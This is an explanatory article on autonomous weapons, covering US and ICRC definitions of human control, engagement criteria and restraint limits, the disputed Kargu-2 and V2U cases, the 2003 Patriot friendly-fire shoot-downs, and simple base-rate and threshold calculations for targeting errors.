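# Limits on firing authority for autonomous weapons: engagement criteria, restraint limits and machine judgement

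## What an autonomous weapon decides and what people decide beforehand

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The person who activates it may not know what it will hit, when or where. People therefore have to decide beforehand what it should attack or spare, and build those decisions into the weapon or include them in the orders that govern its use. Armed forces do this partly with engagement criteria, the conditions that must hold before the weapon may attack a particular object or person. They also set restraint limits, which restrict where, when, how many times and in what circumstances the weapon may attack, even when a target meets the criteria.

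Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reported that there was still no agreed international definition. At the treaty's review conference that November, states gave an expert group two more years to work on a text and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to the news outlet Anews. Much of the debate uses American terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no revised text has appeared publicly, so the January 2023 wording is still the latest public version.

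### The steps of an attack

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy tanks behind a ridge using small drones with warheads. The attack begins with detection, when a camera picks up a warm shape under some trees. Identification means telling whether the shape is a tank, a tractor or one of the brigade's own vehicles. In selection, a person or a machine chooses this tank as the target. A person who holds firing authority, meaning permission to use the weapon, then authorises the strike, and must consider at this point who else is under the trees. Firing covers the release, its timing and the guidance of the warhead in the last seconds. The last step is assessment, which means checking whether the tank is burning and whether the blast hurt anyone else, and deciding whether to send a second drone. Writers on the subject call this sequence the kill chain, though they differ on how many steps they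 divide it into.

The U.S. Department of Defense does not count a weapon as autonomous if an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Such a weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets already selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

A weapon becomes autonomous when software selects the target. Instead of approving an attack on a particular tank, someone has approved, perhaps hours earlier, attacks on whatever fits a description. According to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* as part of a teaching case, the surroundings trigger the weapon when they match a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. Saying that the weapon "decides" means that it matches sensor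 readings against this stored pattern.

### Three classes of weapon and the "loop"

The American classes depend on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service equates this with having a "human in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link, recognise and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate by themselves on impact.

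The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on only after launch. The word "selected" applies loosely here, because the crew relies on tactics and procedure to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when it turns on.

An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can halt an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This arrangement is called "human on the loop". The directive counts such weapons as autonomous, though loose usage often obscures this. People call a weapon without such supervision "human out of the loop" or fully autonomous. In practice, if the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop attacks.

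In the directive, "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as a particular model of tank. If a brigade commander sends drones against tanks that a scout has found behind a ridge, the drones are semi-autonomous weapons. If the order is to attack any tank of that model, they are autonomous weapons, even though the drones and their software may be identical.

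Just Security describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The article suggests that letting the swarm hunt them one by one would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original order. The directive's wording seems to support this. Unless the drones can tell which tanks belonged to the formation, they are attacking a type of target within an area, and no operator has selected the individual tanks.

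### The Harpy: an old weapon without AI

Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. James Vincent described how it works in a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints. A crew fires the Harpy from the ground into a target area, where it can circle for up to nine hours, scanning for radar emissions and dropping onto any radar it finds. Radar crews often switch off because they know their signal acts as a homing beacon, so the Harpy is designed to circle and wait for them to switch on again.

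The crew chooses the area, the moment of launch and the kind of emitter. The weapon does the rest, including choosing the particular radar and diving into it. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, while its manufacturer advertises it as autonomous without qualification. It needs no artificial intelligence, because its target profile is a type of radio signal, which a receiver can compare with signals already on file. Vincent observes that a land mine would also qualify if the only test were whether a machine attacks people without oversight, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines by name.

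A radar signal is a comparatively safe target. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst, told Vincent in an interview that a child walking down a street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, whereas an AI vision system might mistake the child for a soldier. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, so people have to know where civilians are likely to be and keep the weapon away from those places. The ICRC said in 2021 that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons this way, against certain military objects, for limited periods and in areas without civilians. It warned that armed forces were becoming interested in attacking a wider range of targets and in using the weapons in towns.

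### Disputed cases: the Kargu-2 and the V2U

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives on its target and explodes, either under manual control or steering itself by machine vision. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on fighting in Libya in 2020, when the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator (UN Security Council, 2021). Several news outlets took this to mean that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

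The panel's wording supports a weaker claim. The "or" leaves open which machines made the attacks, and a drone programmed to work without a data link may still have had one on the day. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Kallenborn thought that the report heavily implied the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the howitzers and long-range missiles in the same battle make it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

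The Turkish side denies the claim. STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, told the press that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reports. Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the chain for the final order is clear and people control the drone's approach to its target. But he conceded, in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field". STM says that in a live-ammunition test near Ankara, a Kargu swarm flew to the area by itself, split into groups for three targets, and attacked on one operator's command. Both men had good reason to deny autonomous use, and outsiders have little to check them against because, as Kallenborn puts it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

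There is more physical evidence about the V2U, a Russian strike drone, because Ukrainian specialists have examined drones that their forces intercepted. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from one side in the war. In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said that the V2U, then in use on the Sumy front, could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese minicomputer built around an NVIDIA processor module (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). The agency also suggested that the drone navigates by comparing camera footage with stored imagery (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

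*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties. It gives three reasons: intercepted drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need, they carried enough computing power for AI software, and they appeared in battle to choose targets independently and fly in coordinated groups. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators take manual control over a mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the drones were built differently.

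Even the missing radio would not prove that the drone selects its own targets. It rules out approval in flight, but a crew could still choose a target before launch, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. A fast processor shows only what software the drone could run. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which surveys Russian and Ukrainian efforts together, is more sceptical in general and says that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. The drone's reported behaviour in battle would be the best evidence of autonomous selection, but the reports rest largely on Ukrainian accounts. On this evidence, it is hard to say more than that the drone likely selects its own targets.

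### What the law asks of an attack

Even if the brigade's drone has correctly identified a tank, attacking it may still be unlawful. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes further duties. Anews summarises them as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. The farmer on the tractor may not be attacked, and neither may a tank crew that has climbed out with its hands up, because the law also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. If a family is sheltering beside the tank, the commander must not attack when the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires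 those who plan and carry out the attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose a means and a moment that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

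All these duties apply to attacks with autonomous weapons as they do to any other attack, but it is disputed which of them a machine could itself apply. The commander who sends such a weapon must meet at least some of them in advance, based on what is likely to be in the area when the weapon arrives.

### Capability and permission

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, show why it is hard to put a weapon in one class. According to Just Security, they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, which by some measures would make them autonomous. Anduril has marketed them as operator-supervised, with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described stricter human control, in which the operator makes the final call to engage or abort when an Altius finds a potential target. Used that way, the drones are semi-autonomous.

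The directive's definitions allow for this, perhaps by accident. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. The Altius fits both definitions if they are read literally. The U.S. Department of Defense partly resolves the overlap by looking at modes of operation. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the same senior approval as an autonomous weapon, except for some uses such as supervised defence against incoming attacks. Commanders must obtain that approval before using or modifying an exempted weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemption.

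Engineers can test a weapon's capability, but its permission comes from a person, who can narrow or withdraw it by an order or a software setting. Much of the confusion over Libya comes from inferring one from the other. The UN panel described what the drones' programming allowed, and many readers took this as an account of what the drones had done. Demir admitted the capability but denied the permission. The distinction also limits what an outsider can learn by inspecting a weapon. If only permission keeps a capable drone from choosing its own targets, a commander can lift that limit between flights without any visible change to the drone.

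## Engagement criteria: what must be true before the weapon fires

Engagement criteria are usually a list of conditions that must all be met. Before firing, the brigade's drone might need a heat image shaped like a tank, no signal marking the vehicle as friendly, and a position matching the formation that the scout reported. Each added condition prevents some mistaken strikes but also lets some real targets escape, so whoever writes the criteria is choosing which mistakes to risk.

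### Kinds of criteria

A weapon can check a target profile directly because the profile consists of things its sensors measure, such as a radar signal for the Harpy or a vehicle's outline for a camera drone. But a profile can also fit things the commander doesn't want to hit. A profile meant for enemy tanks also fits a captured tank in friendly hands, a burnt-out hull or a good decoy.

Positive identification means establishing what an object is and whose side it is on. American rules of engagement in Iraq defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. That certainty can come from a second sensor, an intelligence report or knowing where one's own units are. Air defenders also use IFF, "identification friend or foe", a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the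 aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an airliner carries no military codes and a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

Other criteria depend on behaviour. In American usage, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. A sensor can register a muzzle flash or a missile closing on a ship. Hostile intent is harder to detect because it requires inferring what someone is going to do from outward signs such as course, speed or a pointed gun.

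When an operator chooses a group of targets, a tank's membership in that group depends on the operator's choice and isn't a physical property of the tank. The weapon can check membership only if it receives that choice in a usable form, such as coordinates, a continuous radar track or an image of that particular vehicle.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders use three terms to set how much identification a crew needs before firing. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

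Suppose a radar detects an aircraft that gives no IFF reply and matches no flight plan. The crew may shoot it down under "weapons free", which allows fire at anything not identified as friendly, but not under "weapons tight", which requires the target to be identified as hostile. A commander might order "free" when friendly and civilian aircraft are staying out of the area, and "tight" when they may be flying among hostile ones.

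Someone must make the same choice in advance for an autonomous weapon. If its software sorts everything into "target" and "not a target", objects it can't identify have to go into one of those two categories. The designer who decides which one has in effect chosen a weapons control status, perhaps without noticing.

### Preset criteria on warships

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system among weapons that for decades have been able to select and engage targets "under defined conditions". Public sources describe such conditions in general terms.

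Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls within a set range and whether its path could bring it into the ship. If so, the gun fires unless the crew stops it. The gun doesn't challenge aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), so its criteria cover only how an object moves. The crew must account for identity when deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic. The same settings would be reckless near an airport, but far out at sea and under missile attack, few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship.

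Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, has more flexible criteria. The crew can write rules that set how the system treats a track, based on features such as its speed, height, direction and IFF response. A rule may label the track, alert an operator or, in the most automated settings, start an engagement. The crew turns rules on and off as the situation changes, and the captain can require a person to approve every shot.

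Human approval does not make up for a poor understanding of what is in the sky. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

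### Why one criterion suits one place and not another

Suppose the brigade's drones carry a classifier, a program that sorts images into "target" and "other vehicle". In tests it flags 95% of true targets and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. The probability that a flagged vehicle is a target depends on these two rates and on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles in the area that are targets.

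| Out of 10,000 vehicles | 2% are targets | 20% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 200 | 2,000 |
| True targets flagged | 190 | 1,900 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is a target | 190 of 288, or about 66% | 1,900 of 1,980, or about 96% |

On a road where 2% of the vehicles are targets, about one in three vehicles the drone flags is something else. On a road where 20% are targets, the figure is about one in 25, even though the drone, its software and its test results are the same. False alarms make up a larger share of flags on the first road because it has more harmless vehicles per target for the classifier to misidentify.

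A test report alone therefore can't establish that a criterion is good enough. Someone also has to estimate what is in the area, and that estimate can go out of date when refugees start using the road or the enemy withdraws its tanks. The U.S. Department of Defense partly allows for this by requiring a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its intended environment or set of targets changes so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This helps when a weapon is moved from desert to city, but a road filling with tractors at harvest time won't trigger a new review.

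### The firing threshold

Is 66% enough to fire on? The answer depends on what a correct attack is worth and what a wrong one costs. Let p be the probability that the flagged vehicle is a target. Let B be the value of a correct attack and C the cost of a wrong one, both in the same units and both compared with holding fire. The attack gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

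pB − (1 − p)C.

Attacking is better than holding fire when this is greater than zero, that is, when pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so the threshold is

p = C/(B + C).

If a wrong attack is as bad as a correct one is good, the drone should fire at any vehicle that is more than 50% likely to be a target. The threshold rises to about 91% if a wrong attack is ten times as bad, and to 99% if it is 99 times as bad. A commander who considers a wrong attack ten times as bad should let the drones attack where 20% of vehicles are targets and keep them away from the road where 2% are.

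Tests and intelligence can supply an estimate of p, but not of B or C. B, the value of destroying a tank, depends on whether the tank is about to overrun an infantry company or is sitting in a field without fuel. C, the harm done by hitting a tractor, includes the farmer's death. Camera images don't contain either quantity, and more training data would not help, because the labels record only what each vehicle was. A program could learn B and C from earlier human decisions, but it would then be repeating the value judgments of the people who made them.

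Any fixed threshold implies a ratio between B and C, even if nobody has discussed either value. An engineer who sets the default at 80% has in effect decided that a wrong attack is four times as bad as a correct attack is good. It would be better if the commander knew the ratio and could change it.

The formula covers only the minimum needed to describe the decision. It uses a single value of C, although mistaking a bus full of people for a target is far worse than mistaking an empty lorry for one. It also requires a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Before treating a score of 0.96 as a 96% probability, engineers have to check that about 96% of objects with that score are targets where the drones will fly. The legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever the expected value, so a large B can't excuse an attack that the law forbids.

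The formula explains why nobody sets the threshold at 100%. A weapon with that threshold would never fire, and its users would lose whatever it was meant to protect. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive. It asks developers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, but gives no figure for "acceptable".

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

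During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise the shot, or in an automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars.

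#### The Tornado, 22 March

A British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that the Tornado's radar track had met all the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile and that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement.

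The system classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Two kinds of IFF could have identified the Tornado. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 was working, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack, but the Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the crew did not know about it.

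The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Had the crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if the original classification had been correct, waiting might have killed the crew. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

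The American and British findings differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, which the defence minister Ivor Caplin reported to Parliament (Caplin, 2004). They included the wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British account is more useful for writing criteria, because transponders will sometimes fail. The failure was fatal here because, under the criteria, a missing signal counted as evidence of a missile.

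A stricter weapons control status might not have saved the aircraft either. Even "weapons hold" lets a crew fire in self-defence, and this crew believed it was under attack.

#### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a second look at each target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews had performed. He writes that radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the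 first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched with its own seeker for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's published summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked it as one. A second battery nearer the front then made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile.

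Hawley's account fills that gap, though he published it 14 years later and the two versions differ on whether the centre ordered a launch or only readiness. If he is right, the system had classified a track that did not come from a missile, and the interceptor happened to find the F/A-18. The order to make the launchers ready also gave permission to fire, and the person giving it either did not know this or forgot.

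Both accounts are relevant to how much a second report adds. Suppose two classifiers with the error rates in the table examine a vehicle on the road where 2% of vehicles are targets, and both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the second flag raises the chance that the vehicle is a target from 66% to over 99%. If the same thing causes both to make mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 66%. The Patriot operators treated the agreement between batteries as strong confirmation, but it would have been strong only if whatever misled one battery was unlikely to mislead the other.

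#### What the numbers show

American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army report on the system's human factors. So 18% of the engagements were mistakes, yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which makes the loss rate roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. It added that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low failure rate could lead to a shoot-down. In this severe case of the base-rate problem, a small error rate produced a large share of wrong attacks because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

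The total of 11 also combines engagements made under two different sets of criteria. Of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles, nine were correct. The only engagement against a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case is too few to give an error rate, but it suggests judging each target profile separately instead of relying on the weapon's overall success rate.

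Hawley doubts that the crews could have done better. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but this finding did not reach operator training. He regards the crews' trust in the system as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, and traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

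After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, which is stricter than "weapons hold". Patriot could engage only with specific permission from the Air Force controller. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did the coalition no harm. The Defense Science Board recommended changes that would keep the weapon useful: repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and giving operators more control over engagements.

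### How broad a "specific target group" can be

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Because the operator already knows about the group, the weapon can rely much less on its own criteria to identify targets. Suppose a scout watches ten enemy tanks drive into a wood that contains no other vehicles. If the brigade sends its drones there at once, nearly anything that looks like a tank will belong to the formation, so a mediocre classifier is good enough.

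Suppose instead that the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, as in Just Security's case, and are in a town with 490 other vehicles. Ten of the 500 vehicles, or 2%, are now targets. If the drones examine them all, on average they will flag nine or ten tanks and about five other vehicles. What the operator knew about vehicles in a wood no longer helps the drones tell one vehicle from another, even though the order hasn't changed and someone could still describe the drones as attacking the group that the operator selected.

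The U.S. Department of Defense uses the word "particular" in each of its examples of such a group. Just Security takes this to suggest that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but notes that the directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be. This leaves room for orders such as "every armoured vehicle in this valley before noon", which an operator could give without having seen a single vehicle. A vehicle that drove into the valley at eleven would then become a target although nobody had selected it. Limits of place and time give the order clear bounds and make the attack less dangerous, but they don't turn a type of target into a selected group.

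One way to test whether an operator has selected specific targets is to ask whether the weapon could hit the right kind of vehicle in the right place and still hit the wrong one. If the operator selected ten particular tanks, it could, because an eleventh tank of the same model might be parked nearby. If the order covers any vehicle that matches a description, this mistake is impossible, because the operator has selected only the description and left the weapon to select the targets.

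This test would be too strict if applied rigidly. A commander who has seen ten tanks of a twelve-tank company has still chosen that company in any ordinary sense, and armies have never needed to see every vehicle before attacking a formation. But the unseen part of the formation should be small, and the weapon needs some way to distinguish the formation from other vehicles, such as continuous tracking from the moment of selection. A drone that loses track of the formation would have to contact the operator again for approval or abandon the attack. Jamming may prevent that contact, so real targets will sometimes escape if the test is read strictly.

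A loose reading of "specific target group" can also change which approvals a weapon needs. If "every armoured vehicle in this valley" counts as such a group, a developer can call a weapon that picks its own targets semi-autonomous and avoid the Pentagon's senior review. Just Security also warns that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if a swarm hunting scattered tanks broke the law.

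## Restraint limits: where, when, how long and how often

Restraint limits determine how many objects a weapon can examine, where and for how long, while engagement criteria determine how it responds to each one. Even with good criteria, a weapon sometimes selects the wrong vehicle, so it makes fewer mistakes if it examines fewer vehicles. Limits can also account for things the weapon can't sense, such as a clinic behind a wall, and can end an attack that nobody is in a position to stop.

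### What each limit does

A limit on area confines the brigade's drones to a patch of ground, usually marked by map coordinates. A faulty classifier is as dangerous as before to vehicles inside the area, but it can't endanger a village ten kilometres away. The limit depends on the drone knowing where it is. If the enemy jams or imitates the satellite signals it navigates by, the drone may cross the boundary while its position reading still shows it inside.

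A time limit helps keep a drone from acting on old information. A scout's report that a road carries no civilians may be reliable for twenty minutes and useless by evening. A time limit is also harder for an enemy to defeat than a boundary, because the drone carries its own clock and will stop on time even if it has strayed.

A cap on engagements limits how many attacks the weapon may make before a person looks at the results. This can stop the weapon from repeating a mistake many times, but it does not prevent the first one.

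Commanders also exclude particular objects and places, such as hospitals, dams and refugee camps, often with a margin around them. These exclusions mostly prevent attacks on genuine targets in or near those places. A drone may correctly identify a tank but have no information about the hospital ward next to it. People who flee set up new camps, so someone has to keep updating the list of exclusions.

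Requiring the absence of civilians is stricter, because it rules out the whole area if any civilians are living or sheltering there. A camera drone can seldom confirm on its own that an area is empty of civilians, since they may be indoors or under trees. Someone has to ensure this by clearing and watching the area, or by choosing somewhere like the open sea. Permission to attack should lapse when the watching stops.

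Recall and self-deactivation deal with a weapon that is no longer needed. Only recall needs a radio link. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already require that people can switch the machine off, or that it fails safely. Failing safely is harder to define for an explosive drone than for a factory robot, which can simply stop, because a drone that stops over a town falls on it.

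*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, sorts such measures into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on the environment and human supervision. Engineers can build only some of these measures into the weapon, since others, such as fences, must be put in place where it is used.

### The limits that the Red Cross recommends

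The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour and effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an ICRC position paper, gives its fullest account of the reasons. The paper's premise is that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. When they activate an autonomous weapon, they must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make, across the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. Nobody could do this for a weapon that might attack anything anywhere, so the limits must make the judgement manageable.

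The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The law also permits attacks on ordinary objects that become military through their location, purpose or use, but that status can change. A tank will probably still be a military objective when the drone arrives, whereas a civilian lorry requisitioned by soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it. To a sensor, that lorry also resembles one carrying a fleeing family.

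The limits on duration and area exist because circumstances change after a weapon is activated. The longer the operation and the larger the area, the more likely it is that a change will invalidate the user's judgement. An earlier statement, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, adds that these limits should tie human judgement to "a specific attack". An order covering a province for a month would be hard to describe as a specific attack.

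The limit on scale includes a cap on the number of engagements, which the position paper bases on proportionality. The user has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without knowing where or when the strikes will fall, and each additional strike adds to what the user has to foresee. The paper says that the user must weigh the advantage of each strike separately unless several strikes serve one objective, such as disabling an air-defence network.

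The paper would also confine autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. In cities, soldiers and civilians are mixed, and damage to a power or water supply harms people far from the blast. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, had suggested looser treaty wording, with limits on place, time and situation "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". Under that wording, an autonomous weapon could be used in an area with a lone farmhouse, but not under the paper's later wording, which the ICRC (2026) repeated in March. The difference matters to the brigade because farmers are usually still present on farmland where tanks operate.

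Finally, the ICRC asks that users be able, as far as feasible, to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. The law requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and they can't do so if the weapon doesn't respond to their commands. A weapon that users can't control in this way would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a back-up that permanently ends its operation, such as a battery that runs out.

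These are recommendations, and states disagree about how much of them existing law already requires. Part of the dispute is about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, but acknowledges that views differ. If it began only when the weapon selected something to strike, the user's knowledge at launch would matter less. But no person makes a decision at that point, so anyone who holds this view has to explain who judges whether the attack is lawful.

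The ICRC also appeals to current practice. It says armed forces keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians, fix many of them in place, and have an operator supervise almost all of them in real time. Forces can evidently work within such limits when they defend ships and bases, but this is weaker evidence that they could do so with drones that search for tanks.

### Setting criteria and limits together

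Suppose the brigade's drones must search 40 square kilometres containing 200 vehicles that aren't targets, with 50 more arriving every hour. As in the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of such vehicles. In four hours the drones will examine 200 + 4 × 50 = 400 of them and wrongly flag four on average, which means four wrong attacks if the drones attack whatever they flag.

In general, let f be the false-alarm rate, a the share of the area that the drones search, N the number of other vehicles there at the start, r the number arriving per hour and T the length of the search in hours. With traffic spread evenly, the expected number of false alarms is

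E = f × a × (N + rT).

| Search | Other vehicles examined | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 40 square km for 4 hours | 400 | 4 |
| 40 square km for 30 minutes | 225 | 2.25 |
| 4 square km for 4 hours | 40 | 0.4 |
| 4 square km for 30 minutes | 22.5 | about 0.2 |

Cutting both area and time reduces the expected number of wrong attacks from four to about 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one falls from 98% to about 20%. Most of the gain comes from the smaller area, because a shorter search doesn't avoid the vehicles that were there at the start, which were half of those in the long search. On a busy motorway, where r is large compared with N, the time limit would have a larger effect.

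A stricter criterion could achieve some of the same reduction. If engineers raised the firing threshold until f fell to 0.1%, the drones could search the whole area for four hours and expect 0.4 false alarms, as many as in the four-hour search of a tenth of the area. With the stricter threshold, the drones would miss more tanks within the area they search, whereas with the smaller area they would miss any tanks outside it. The engineer who sets f and the commander who sets a and T together determine the expected number of false alarms, so neither can judge whether it is acceptable without knowing what the other has chosen.

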